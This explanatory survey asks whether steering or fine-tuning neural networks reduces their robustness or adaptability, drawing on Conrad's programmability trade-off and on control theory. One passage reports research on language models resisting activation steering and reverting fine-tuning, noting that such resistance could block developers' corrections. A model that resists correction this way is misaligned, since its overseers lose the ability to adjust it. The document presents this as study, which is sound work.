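# Does steering or fine-tuning a learned system reduce its robustness or adaptability?

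## What control, robustness and adaptability mean, and how each is measured

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote down. The most familiar examples are neural networks, particularly large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People who want a trained network to behave in a certain way can instruct it, alter its internal activity while it runs (steering) or train it further (fine-tuning). Researchers in machine learning, control engineering and biology have all asked, in some form, whether such control makes a system cope less well with new conditions or learn new things less easily. Their answers are hard to compare because they often use the same words for different things.

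### From a pretrained network to a controlled one

A neural network passes lists of numbers, its activations, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list h by a table of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear step, a layer computes

new h = W h + b

Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a piece of data, computes how far the output was from the right one (the loss), adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. For a language model, the first and broadest round of training, called pretraining, trains the model only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, continues text fluently, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an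 answer. Post-training is all the later training that shapes behaviour.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) sorts methods of control by whether they change the input, the activations or the weights. Prompting changes the input and leaves the weights as they were. The user writes an instruction or puts a few worked examples before the question, and the model picks up the task from the text, which researchers call in-context learning. The main weakness of prompting is that small changes in wording or in the order of the examples can change the result.

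Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged. In the simplest version, a researcher runs the model on texts that express a concept and texts that do not, averages each group's activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector v. While the model generates text, the researcher adds m·v to the activations at that layer, where the multiplier m is the steering strength. Setting m to zero restores the original model.

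Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences and provides the scores. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists lower scores on some benchmarks as a limitation of RLHF, and reports that those scores stayed down even when developers mixed pretraining updates back in.

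LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits which numbers training can change, and it can be used with imitation or reward. It freezes a layer's weights W and trains an addition BA, the product of two thin tables B and A. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, W holds 16 million numbers, while B and A together hold 64,000 at rank 8.

These methods look less different on paper than in practice. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write them all as one formula:

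new h = (W + m₁ΔW) h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only the bias term, LoRA adds a low-rank update to W, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer can change both W and the bias. A fixed steering vector therefore shifts every activation by the same amount, while the shift from a weight change depends on h. Under this formula, the strength of fine-tuning can be adjusted after training by scaling ΔW, much as the strength of steering can. The formula does not cover prompting, and it describes the form of a change but not its consequences.

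### Robustness of what, to what

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found robustness ill-defined, with different sub-fields of machine learning approaching it from different viewpoints. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) propose that a claim about robustness must specify a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (how far the modifier may change) and a tolerance (how much movement in the target is acceptable). The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance. The claim "fine-tuning reduces robustness" is too incomplete to be true or false until all four are specified. For a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the target might be its accuracy, the modifier the X-ray machine, the domain the machines of five named hospitals, and the tolerance three percentage points.

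Most machine learning research on robustness varies the input. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was tuned on (in-distribution) and the data it is later given (out-of-distribution). Freiesleben and Grote describe a system that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading diabetic eye disease during development but, in a field study in Thailand, could not grade many images because the lighting was poor. Some shifts are adversarial, meaning that someone designs the altered input to cause an error.

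The usual measure of robustness is accuracy on a shifted test set, compared with accuracy on an ordinary one. Ranking models by their drop in accuracy can give the opposite result from ranking them by their accuracy under the shift. If one model falls from 90% to 80% and another from 75% to 72%, the second is more stable, but the first is still more accurate under the shift. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticises the reliance on task accuracy altogether, arguing that it lacks a theoretical justification. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason for caution in *How Perturbations Propagate*. When they fed typos, corrupted text and shuffled words to small language models, output scores missed part of what these disturbances did inside the models.

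Some tests measure whether the effect of the control carries over to new inputs, which is easy to confuse with whether the model itself stays accurate. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) steer a model with English material, then divide the average improvement on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts by the improvement on English ones. A ratio near 1 means that the steering carries over, but it does not show whether the steered model is still good at arithmetic in Korean.

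Robustness to internal disturbance concerns damage to the network itself. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, added noise to eight models, set weights to zero, removed neurons or whole layers, and compressed the models by standard methods, all at rising doses. They scored each task as

(accuracy after damage − chance) / (accuracy when intact − chance)

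On a four-option test, where guessing earns 25%, a fall from 85% to 55% leaves a score of 0.5. The score corrects for chance because a ruined model still gets a quarter of such a test right. The answer format also affects the results. When the models had to write an answer twice in a fixed template, 83% of the errors at intermediate damage broke the template. Most of these still contained the right answer, so counting them as lost knowledge would have been a mistake. All eight models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment provides a way to measure fragility but doesn't show whether tuning adds to it.

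Steering disturbs a model internally in a chosen direction, so researchers run capability benchmarks before and after. Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's on tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, safety and fluency, reversing the sign where needed so that a positive number always means the steered model did worse.

Robustness to attempts to change a model's behaviour is better called "resistance". In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards subjects unrelated to the question and checked whether they recovered mid-answer. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model they tried, openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports resistance to fine-tuning too, with post-trained models returning quickly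 towards their pretraining distribution when someone trains them in the opposite direction.

Resistance can be an obstacle to control. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the same recovery could protect a model from an attacker or block a correction by its developers, since the model cannot distinguish the two. A method that lowers resistance may therefore be doing what its user wants, so whether the reduction counts as a drawback depends on who is trying to change the model. One can measure resistance by the steering strength, or the amount of training, that a given change in behaviour requires. Behaviour alone is an imperfect measure, though. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models whose behaviour score had returned to its starting point still carried a measurable trace of the earlier training.

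### Adaptability from context and by further training

A system can survive a disturbance by standing firm or by changing itself. Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke (2022), in *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems*, count both as robustness and give the ability to change a definition of its own. Adaptability is minus the expected cost of becoming able to do a new task, given the tasks that the system has already learned:

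adaptability = −E[cost(system, history, new task)]

The resources measured may be examples, trial runs or computing time. The definition is useful here because it includes a model's history. Fine-tuning adds to that history, which can make the next task require more or less of these resources.

A language model's ability to adapt to its prompt needs two separate tests, because it covers two abilities, as *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) argues. The first is elicitation, in which examples in the prompt bring out a skill the model already has, such as judging whether a film review is favourable. The second is in-context steerability (unrelated to steering vectors), in which the examples carry information the model could not have had, such as how a particular person answers survey questions, and the model must let them override its expectations. Sorensen and colleagues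 put a description and a growing number of examples into the prompt, then record accuracy on the next item and the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the actual answer. They compare the base and instruction-tuned releases of the same model. Instruction tuning often hurt in-context steerability but mostly left elicitation intact, so testing only elicitation would have missed the problem.

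Plasticity is a network's adaptability through further training, meaning how well and how fast it can still learn something new. It is distinct from forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through later training, because how much a network forgets does not determine how fast it learns. To measure plasticity, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in rotation. After each full cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language absent from the rotation, and then discarded it. They measured the area under the curve of Vietnamese loss against training steps, where a smaller area means faster learning. After enough cycles, the area grew in every model they trained.

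The area combines learning speed and final loss, so it is best to look at each separately. Two copies may end at the same loss even if one gets there in a third of the steps. The area can also be low because earlier training happened to teach something useful for the second task, and this head start can hide a real decline in the ability to learn.

### Three claims inside the word "trade-off"

Measuring a trade-off requires a measure of control as well as a measure of its cost. Yang and colleagues have another language model rate each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the wanted concept. Xu and colleagues compare the probabilities of two matched answers, one expressing the concept and one expressing its opposite, and call the log of the ratio of these probabilities the preference. Their measure of utility is based on the sum of the two probabilities, so it falls when the model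 shifts probability to other replies.

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a company wants a model to reply formally and tries six settings.

| Setting | Formal replies | Accuracy on a shifted test set |
|---|---|---|
| A. No control | 10% | 80% |
| B. Steering, strength 1 | 40% | 78% |
| C. Steering, strength 2 | 70% | 70% |
| D. Steering, strength 4 | 65% | 45% |
| E. Fine-tuning, large steps | 60% | 60% |
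| F. Fine-tuning, small steps | 70% | 76% |

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. F dominates C, D and E. No setting in the table dominates A, B or F, so these three form the frontier, which Mayer and colleagues call the Pareto front. Along the frontier, accuracy falls as formality rises, by 4 points from A to F. A researcher who had tried only A and D would have reported a loss of 35 points, even though D is less formal than F.

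A researcher who reports a trade-off may mean only that one badly chosen setting produced a loss. An easy check is to vary the strength, the learning rate and the amount of data, and see whether another setting of the same method dominates the bad one. An experiment at a single setting cannot show this, so Yang and colleagues plot a curve over steering strengths for each adjustable method.

A stronger claim is that increasing control with present methods usually reduces robustness or adaptability. Evidence for it would be a frontier that still slopes downwards across many models, tasks and methods after researchers have tuned each method with equal care. That frontier would describe only the methods tried so far. A new setting G with 75% formal replies and 81% accuracy would dominate every setting in the table, including the uncontrolled model. Sorensen and colleagues found something like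 G for in-context steerability, using a different tuning recipe that usually matched the base model and sometimes beat it. However, their recipe taught models to reproduce varied distributions of answers rather than to chat, so it is unclear how much it improves ordinary control.

The strongest claim is that steering or fine-tuning reduces robustness or adaptability in every possible system. The theoretical biologist Michael Conrad made a claim of this kind about programmability, efficiency and adaptability. Experiments cannot establish such a claim, because an untested method might be an exception. Establishing it requires a proof from stated assumptions and some reason to believe that real networks satisfy them. One working system that meets the assumptions and loses neither robustness nor adaptability would refute it.

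### What different kinds of evidence can show

Only theory can support a claim about all possible systems, but its weak point is usually applying its assumptions to an actual trained network. Controlled experiments change one thing in a model and measure the difference, so they can show that an intervention caused a loss, but only for the models and settings tested, which are often small. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that more training pressure led to more loss of steerability, a pattern that is harder to attribute to chance than a single before-and-after difference.

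Released models have the opposite strengths. They are trained at full scale and people actually use them, but a base model and its post-trained version differ in data, training length and expected prompt format all at once. The OLMo-3 family includes a published checkpoint for each stage of training, so there are fewer differences between one model and the next. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) used these checkpoints to test at which stage a model becomes harder to steer. The results were hard to interpret, as is typical of such comparisons. The base model scored zero, possibly because it did not follow the test's instructions, and the later checkpoints differed only slightly.

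Comparison across fields can show whether similar losses of robustness or adaptability occur in systems that share no parts or history. Engineers ask how little outside effort moves a system to a chosen state (controllability) and how small a change to its parameters makes it unstable (the stability margin). Biologists ask how readily a lineage produces useful heritable variation (evolvability). A loss that recurs across these fields would suggest a common cause and might help researchers decide where to look in a neural network. Effect sizes do not carry over from one field to another, and definitions do so only if researchers specify the target, modifier, domain and tolerance for each field.

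## Conrad's argument that programmability costs efficiency and adaptability

Michael Conrad, who worked in computer science at Wayne State University, wanted to know why organisms evolve so readily when computer programs seem unable to. From the 1980s he developed an answer that applies to computing systems in general. Conrad and Zauner stated it most clearly in *Conformation-Based Computing* (2003) as the trade-off principle, which holds that programmability, efficiency and evolutionary adaptability are incompatible, so a system can be highly programmable only by giving up some of the other two. Their support for the principle is a theoretical argument in three steps, about counting, interactions and compression.

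### What makes a system programmable

Conrad called a system "programmable" only if a user can set its starting state and explicitly invoke formal rules for moving from one state to the next, which the system must then follow rigidly. The rules fit in a finite "user's manual". Programmability is structural when it lies in the material parts of the machine. Engineers can add parts to a digital computer without rewriting the manual for the parts already there. *The geometry of evolution* (Conrad, 1990) argues that this is possible only if the number of interactions affecting any one part stays constant as the machine grows, as when a logic gate keeps its two inputs however many gates are added.

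Computing with DNA shows what such rules exclude. In 1994 Leonard Adleman demonstrated a method that solves small problems by letting strands of DNA pair up. His method is programmable because simple pairing rules predict what forms in the test tube. Conrad and Zauner (1998), in *DNA as a vehicle for the self-assembly model of computing*, pointed out that the rules hold only if the experimenter suppresses, or leaves unused, the many other ways in which the molecules twist and affect one another. They proposed a design that would use this twisting to classify patterns. In that design the pairing step is programmable but the later steps aren't, so programmability can vary within a device.

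The principle's claim that programmability reduces efficiency predates the 2003 statement. In *On design principles for a molecular computer* (1985), Conrad argued that computers based on protein enzymes could in principle be both evolvable and more efficient at tasks such as pattern recognition. In their 1998 paper, Conrad and Zauner traced the claim about programmability to that article and a 1988 book chapter.

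### Counting the possible behaviours

Suppose a computer must answer every n-bit input with an m-bit output. A table of its behaviour has 2ⁿ rows with m bits in each, so a full specification takes

m × 2ⁿ bits

With three input bits and one output bit, the table has 8 rows. There are 2⁸ = 256 such tables, so a user must supply 8 bits to choose freely among them. Conrad and Zauner gave the example of a computer that must sort black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels by whether they contain some feature. Here n is 100 and m is 1, so specifying an arbitrary sorting takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 10²⁰ gigabytes.

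Some sortings need far less. A program that picks out the all-black image can be very short, because every row of the table but one has the same entry. However, there are only 2ᵇ programs of b bits, so they cover at most this share of the tables:

2ᵇ / 2^(m × 2ⁿ)

In the three-bit case, 4-bit programs can specify at most 16 of the 256 tables. Programs short enough for a person to store can specify almost none of the tables in the image case. Conrad and Zauner therefore describe the "general-purpose" computer as a specialised device for tasks with short descriptions.

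The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite system. A network whose weights take up b bits is one of at most 2ᵇ networks, so the same limit applies to the share of functions that training can reach. Conrad and Zauner accepted that adaptation may reach no more functions than programming does. They argued that different architectures make different tables reachable, and that in an adaptive system the complexity need not come from a programmer. Neural networks are evidence for this, since training sets billions of weights that nobody could have written by hand. The counting argument is therefore a good reason to train systems instead of programming them, but not a reason to expect that steering a trained system makes it less adaptable.

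### Counting the interactions

A system of n particles offers up to about n² interactions between pairs. If each part must keep its manual as the system grows, each part can take only a fixed number of inputs, C, and the whole system can use only Cn interactions. The usable share is

Cn / n² = C/n

With 1,000 parts and C = 4, the machine can use 4,000 of a million possible interactions, or 0.4%. With a million parts, the share falls to 0.0004%. If the machine runs serially, with only K parts active at a time, the share is K/n², which falls faster as n grows. Conrad and Zauner added that each formal part must itself contain many particles, because a large aggregate is easier to make follow simple rules than a single molecule. A programmable machine therefore needs many particles for a given complexity of behaviour.

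The formula compares upper limits on efficiency, which Conrad defined as A/n², where A is the number of interactions that contribute to the function. A programmable machine cannot exceed C/n on this measure, while an unprogrammed one could in principle reach 1. Having many interactions is not enough to approach that limit, since a glass of water has an enormous number of them and performs no useful computation. The argument doesn't establish how many of an unprogrammed machine's interactions would contribute to its function, so it doesn't show how close such a machine would get to 1.

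In 1990 Conrad described the redundant parts that make an organism evolvable as a burden on it, and expected the most evolvable structures to be less effective thermodynamically. In 2003, however, he and Zauner put high efficiency and high adaptability on the same side of the trade-off with programmability. These views are consistent only if "efficiency" in the trade-off principle means the amount of computing obtained from a given number of particles, rather than the energy used.

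There is little evidence from working devices. Conrad and Zauner built a table-top device in which an enzyme computes exclusive-or, a function that gives one answer when two inputs match and the other when they differ. They represented an input of 1 by adding a magnesium salt, let the reaction run for 10 seconds and measured how much ultraviolet light the mixture absorbed. A single threshold could correctly sort the readings from all 135 input pairs. The device showed that an enzyme can compute the function, but a few transistors do so far faster, and Conrad and Zauner attributed the 10 seconds to their instruments. *SENECA* (2023), which describes a programmable chip for running brain-like networks, is more relevant to current hardware. According to the chip's designers, added flexibility takes up chip area and increases both power use and the energy used per operation. They say it may also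 allow optimisations that improve performance on the whole application, for instance by reducing data movement, so a task could use less energy overall.

*Breaking of the Trade-Off Principle between Computational Universality and Efficiency* (Gunji and Uragami, 2020) is the most direct published challenge to the efficiency claim. Gunji and Uragami simulated elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. Each cell's next value depends on its own state and its two neighbours' states, so a rule is one of the 256 three-bit tables counted above. They measured a rule's universality as the share of all possible rows it could produce across all starting rows, and its efficiency by the average time it took to reach them. When all cells updated together, the best efficiency fell as universality rose. But when each cell skipped its update with a certain probability, about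 half of the rules were more efficient than the best synchronous rules with the same universality.

The trade-off was clearly specific to one method of operation, but the result has little bearing on Conrad's principle because Gunji and Uragami's measure of universality does not measure programmability. The rule that leaves every cell unchanged gets the highest possible score, since any row can be "reached" by starting from it, yet the rule computes nothing. They also did not measure evolvability.

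### Why compression might make a program fragile

The third step concerns adaptability. A short program that generates a large table uses each of its bits many times, so changing one bit will in general change many outputs. Conrad and Zauner observed that one could always improve the table gradually, entry by entry, but that variation acts on the program, not the table. Evolution therefore cannot improve the table in small steps.

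Conrad had already calculated how much small steps matter. If a population of size A needs k particular mutations simultaneously, and each has probability p, the waiting time scales as

1 / (A × pᵏ)

If the mutations can come one at a time, with a viable organism at every stage, the waiting time is less than about k / (A′ × p), where A′ is the smallest population at any stage. With p at one in ten billion, needing two mutations at once instead of one slows evolution by a factor of ten billion. Conrad put computer programs in the slow category, where several changes must occur together. He wrote that a single change to the code is rarely acceptable and that evolving programs by variation and selection is "unworkable".

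Organisms avoid this problem, on his account, by having many redundant parts joined by many weak interactions. Such a system might be expected to be unstable. For systems wired at random, Conrad cited a result by the ecologist Robert May: as a system grows, it almost certainly becomes unstable if

s × √(nq) > 1

where s is the average strength of an interaction, n the number of parts and q the probability that two parts interact. With 1,000 parts and half of all pairs connected, s has to stay below about 0.045. Many interactions are therefore compatible with stability if each one is weak, and breaking a weak one changes the behaviour only slightly. Conrad also reasoned that the number of possible variations is greatest when about half of the possible interactions are present. Each part then interacts with about n/2 others, a number that grows with the system, so an organism built this way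 cannot be structurally programmable.

A highly compressed program need not be fragile throughout. For example, a table might have a million entries, of which the first 1,000 are random bits and the rest are zeros. Its shortest program is roughly a copy of the 1,000 random bits plus a brief instruction to fill in the zeros. The program is about a thousand times shorter than the table, but flipping any one of the copied bits changes exactly one output. Only the brief instruction is fragile. This is consistent with Conrad and Zauner's wording, because they wrote that a changed bit has radical effects "in general".

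### Redundant and modular programs

Conrad named rule-based programming as an exception to his view that programs cannot evolve in pieces, because a programmer can add or delete individual rules without changing the others. The exception did not cover the inference engine, which applies the rules.

Conrad was more doubtful about redundancy. He and Zauner described it as a kind of decompression that can make a program less fragile, but they argued that it gives only fault tolerance in a system whose parts do not organise themselves. A spare copy of a subroutine keeps a program running when the first copy fails, but it doesn't produce the intermediate forms through which one function could turn into another.

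Measurements on ordinary software contradict Conrad's description of programs as fragile. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, 14 of them production software, and ran each program's own test suite. The programs totalled more than 150,000 lines of code. On average, 36.8% of the changes were neutral, meaning that the program still passed all its tests, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. For example, swapping two recursive calls in a sorting routine changes the order of the work but leaves the sorted list the same. The results held for both source code and assembly instructions, which are closer to what the processor runs.

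However, neutral changes are not the same as gradual ones, and about 63% of all the changes tested made a program fail at least one test. A second experiment came closer to testing adaptability. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, without using the tests that would have revealed the bugs. In 8 of the 11 programs, at least one variant passed the withheld test. One success among 5,000 is a low standard, but Conrad's account suggests a worse result. Schulte and colleagues also cite earlier work in which evolutionary methods repaired real bugs in C programs, which is hard to reconcile with the word "unworkable".

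These results refute Conrad's empirical claim about programs as people write them. They do not refute his conditional claim, because programmers do not write the shortest possible code. Real software contains repetition and checks that rarely matter, so by Conrad's own reasoning it should tolerate some damage. A fair test would compress the same program to different degrees and see whether the share of neutral mutations falls. In a bibliography note on the 1988 chapter, Langdon also objects that its passage on evolution seems to use wrong mutation rates and to ignore neutral mutations and gene duplication. The 1990 paper does discuss changes that have no effect on fitness, but only in organisms.

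### The simulation clause and neural networks

Conrad and Zauner qualified the principle, writing that structural programmability does not absolutely preclude adaptability, because a programmable machine can simulate an adaptable system. Mutations must then act on the simulated system, not the underlying program. They expected the computation this simulation requires to put a "severe practical limit" on how much evolvability survives.

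Digital organisms, a direct application of this clause, are self-replicating programs that mutate, interact and compete in a simulated world on an ordinary computer. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) describes how biologists use them to study questions that are hard or impossible to study in natural systems. The mutations change programs written for a virtual processor and do not alter the real one.

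In the 2003 paper, Conrad and Zauner granted that simple, rule-bound parts running in parallel can organise themselves, as in an artificial neural network, but held that the network in doing so loses its "effective programmability", a user's ability to make it do something by invoking rules. They considered this the main advantage of rule-bound parts, so they concluded that engineers might as well build such a network from context-sensitive parts such as proteins.

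Conrad's description applies differently to a present-day pretrained network and to the chip that simulates it. The chip is structurally programmable, and each of its gates has a fixed number of inputs. In the network's 4,000-by-4,000 layer, used earlier to illustrate LoRA, every output depends on all 4,000 inputs, and doubling the layer's width doubles that number. Simulating these 16 million interactions takes the chip 16 million multiplications for every token the layer processes. Small changes to a weight usually have small effects, so the network has the gradual response that Conrad thought programs lacked, and training can proceed by slight adjustments.

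Pretrained networks therefore fall under the simulation clause and do not refute the principle. They are easy to direct with plain-language instructions, but they aren't programmable in Conrad's sense, because no finite manual specifies exactly what each instruction, or each rewording of it, will do. A network would count against the principle if it behaved exactly as a finite manual specified in every context, with no loss of efficiency or ability to learn.

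The clause makes the principle much weaker. If any adaptable program counts as a simulation, the principle is only a claim about efficiency, and Conrad and Zauner gave no figure for the efficiency lost. They wrote in 2003 that no existing computer program could tell chairs from other objects without special markings, because chairs vary too much for any reasonably short description. Trained networks on digital chips now do this routinely. Conrad and Zauner were right that the ability would have to come from an adaptive process, since no programmer wrote the description. They seem to have been wrong that rule-bound hardware would be a serious obstacle. They also gave little weight to an advantage of digital hardware, that a developer can copy a trained network exactly onto thousands of machines.

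### From programmability to steering and fine-tuning

Structural programmability describes how the parts of a machine behave, while steering and fine-tuning push an already trained network towards certain behaviour. Applying Conrad's principle to steering and fine-tuning is an inference, and most of his argument does not apply to them.

The interaction argument fails for both steering and fine-tuning. Steering leaves every weight in place, so the layer with 16 million interactions still has 16 million. Fine-tuning does not normally remove weights either, even when LoRA keeps the change small, so the network becomes no simpler. Conrad's argument would apply better to a control method that cut most of a network's connections to make it predictable.

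The compression argument might apply to tuned models in a modified form. If developers train a model until nearly all its answers follow a short specification, such as a fixed tone and format, its behaviour becomes easier to describe. Many answers may also come to depend on the same few internal features, so damage to those features could change all those answers at once. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Conrad's argument does not prove it, because he reasoned from the length of the program and tuning does not change the number of weights. Researchers could test it by making random weight changes of equal size to a model before and after tuning, and counting how many answers change in each case.

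A passage in Conrad's 1990 paper suggests the opposite conclusion. He described genes as coarse and fine knobs that adjust an organism's development, and compared this with work by the mathematicians Gel'fand and Tsetlin on controlling animal movement. They had studied systems in which one group of parameters changes performance greatly and another changes it only a little. Conrad remarked that structures with good controllability of this kind, which is looser than control engineers' definition, would also have good evolvability. Steering strength is a fine knob if small increases produce small changes in behaviour. If Conrad's remark is right, a network that responds gradually to steering should also adapt easily.

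## Proven limits in control engineering and networks

Conrad argued for his principle in general terms, whereas control engineers define controllability precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Several of these theorems describe a trade-off between control and some kind of robustness, and each holds for every system that meets its assumptions. But those assumptions are strict, and most of the theorems apply only to linear systems whose rules stay fixed over time. In a linear system, doubling every input and starting value doubles every later value.

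### Control energy and the stability margin

The simplest case has one variable x and one outside input u:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

At each step, the system multiplies its current value by a constant a and adds the input. If a is between −1 and 1, the system is stable because disturbances fade. The control energy is the sum of the squared inputs, so one input of 1 uses 1 unit of energy, while two inputs of 0.5 use 0.5 units in total.

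Suppose a controller has to bring x from 0 to 1. An input made k steps before the end has shrunk to aᵏ of its original size by the time it counts. The controllability Gramian W adds up the squares of these factors. Over a long period it comes to

W = 1 + a² + a⁴ + … = 1/(1 − a²)

The least energy needed to reach 1 is 1/W = 1 − a². The stability margin, the smallest change in a that stops disturbances from fading, is 1 − |a|.

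| a | Least energy to reach 1 | Stability margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When a is 0.5, the plan that uses the least energy ends with pushes of 0.1875, 0.375 and 0.75. When a is 0.99, the system keeps nearly all of every push, so a long run of tiny pushes adds up to 1. Accidental disturbances add up in the same way. The least energy needed to reach 1 is always between one and two times the margin, so in this system low-energy control requires a small margin. Saving energy also requires time, because a controller with only one step needs an energy of 1 to reach 1, whatever the value of a.

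In a network, x becomes a list of values, one for each node. A table A holds the weights of the links, and a table B records which nodes receive outside input:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

W = BBᵀ + A BBᵀ Aᵀ + A² BBᵀ (Aᵀ)² + …

The least energy for reaching a state s is sᵀW⁻¹s, where the raised T means that rows and columns change places. In *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013) showed that this energy can be very large, using a chain in which each node passes half its value to the next and only the first node receives input. The chain is controllable, since some input can bring it to any state. But in a chain of ten nodes, an input of 1 reaches the last node as 1/512, so setting that node to 1 takes an input of 512 and an energy of 262,144. They also proved that in stable, symmetric networks, the energy for the hardest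 target grows exponentially with the number of nodes if the number of control nodes is fixed.

Calling a network *controllable* therefore means little without a limit on energy. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) proposes a stricter definition based on the ratio between the Gramian's largest and smallest eigenvalues, which describe how far a given amount of energy moves the network in its easiest and hardest directions. Under this definition, a network is controllable only if the ratio stays below a limit that depends on the measurement or computing error and the precision the user needs.

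### The trade-off in whole networks

The relation between energy and margin survives in larger networks, but as a bound instead of an equation. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, considered linear networks that change continuously over time. Their margin r is the smallest change to the link weights that makes the network unstable. Their measure of responsiveness, R, is the average of the Gramian's eigenvalues. If c of the n nodes receive input, and every pair of nodes affects each other equally, then

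R ≤ (c/n) × 1/(2r)

For 100 nodes, 10 inputs and a margin of 0.5, R cannot exceed 0.1. Raising this limit to 0.2 requires halving the margin or doubling the number of inputs. If the network grows while the number of inputs stays fixed, the limit falls.

An average can hide directions in which the network barely moves, and Pasqualetti and colleagues call R only an indirect measure of controllability. The 2013 paper had already warned that choosing control nodes to maximise the sum of the eigenvalues does not guarantee controllability, and often gives a poor result for the hardest target. However, the average energy for reaching a random state of size 1 is never less than 1/R. Putting this together with the bound gives

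average energy ≥ 2r × n/c

In the network of 100 nodes, the average energy is at least 10. A symmetric network with a large margin therefore cannot be controlled with little energy on average unless enough of its nodes receive input. But a fragile network can also take a lot of energy to control, so reducing the margin doesn't by itself make control easier.

The ceiling is higher for asymmetric networks:

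R ≤ (c/n) × (1 + 4‖A − Aᵀ‖/(3πr)) × 1/r

Here ‖A − Aᵀ‖ measures how unequal the links are in the two directions. To see why this asymmetry matters, suppose each node in the ten-node chain passes on twice its value instead of half. An input of 1/512 then sets the last node to 1. Adding a link of weight 1/512 from the last node back to the first would keep a disturbance circulating forever, and a slightly stronger link would make it grow. Checking only how fast disturbances die out would miss this fragility, because without the added link any disturbance runs off the end within ten steps.

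Pasqualetti and colleagues also simulated a series of simplified ecosystems produced by an algorithm that adjusts the interactions between species to increase their total abundance. As the algorithm progressed, the ecosystems became more responsive and more fragile, although it was not designed to increase fragility. In a model of 101 vehicles driving in a line, responsiveness and fragility both rose with speed. These simulations show that optimising a network for something else can reduce its stability margin, but they are not independent evidence for the theorem, since any linear network must obey it.

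The Gramian is also relevant to robustness because it gives the size of the fluctuations caused by random noise entering through the input nodes. A network that responds strongly to its controller therefore responds strongly to noise arriving by the same route. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that larger fluctuations can be useful because they let a system explore more states in search of a better one.

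### How many nodes a controller must reach

The difficulty of controlling a network can also mean the number of nodes that need outside input. Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off Between Controllability and Robustness in Diffusively Coupled Networks*, studied networks of agents that keep moving towards their neighbours' values, as robots might when settling on a common heading. Agents that also receive outside input are called leaders. The strengths of real links are uncertain, so they asked how many leaders a network needs for full control whatever the link strengths.

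They measured robustness by the Kirchhoff index:

K = N × (1/λ₂ + 1/λ₃ + … + 1/λ_N)

N is the number of agents, and each λ is the rate at which one pattern of disagreement between them dies out. If independent noise of unit strength hits every agent, their values scatter around the average with a long-run variance of K/(2N²), so a lower index K means more robustness to noise. The index also falls when more and shorter paths connect the agents, so it partly reflects how well the network would survive losing a link.

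| Ten agents, all links of strength 1 | Leaders needed | Kirchhoff index | Variance under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a line | 1 | 165 | 0.83 |
| Design with few leaders, diameter 3 | 3 | 22.75 | 0.11 |
| Most robust design, diameter 3 | 6 or 7 | 12.73 | 0.06 |
| Fully connected | 9 | 9 | 0.05 |

In a line, one leader at the end can control all the other agents, because each is at a different distance from it and so responds differently. In the fully connected network, any two agents that are not leaders are linked to the same other agents. If all the links are equally strong, no input can make these two agents differ once their values are equal, so nine of the ten agents must be leaders.

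The two middle designs have a diameter of 3, so the shortest path between any two agents has at most three links. For a given number of agents N and diameter D, the most robust networks are clique chains, which are rows of groups where every agent is linked to everyone in its own group and the neighbouring groups. Abbas and colleagues proved that a clique chain with a diameter above 2 needs N − D − 1 or N − D leaders. They also constructed networks that need at most (N − 1)/D leaders, rounded up. With 50 agents and a diameter of 7, the clique chain needs 42 or 43 leaders and has an index of 139, while their construction needs 7 leaders and has an index of 302.

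The trade-off in the table is uneven. Going from one leader to three lowers the index by 86%, while the clique chain requires at least three more leaders for a much smaller reduction. Part of that smaller reduction comes from the clique chain's extra links (36, compared with 24 in the three-leader design), since adding a link always lowers the index. The leader counts for clique chains are proven, but Abbas and colleagues leave open whether some other network with equally few leaders is more robust than theirs, so the exact trade-off between robustness and ease of control is unknown.

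### Feedback and Bode's integral

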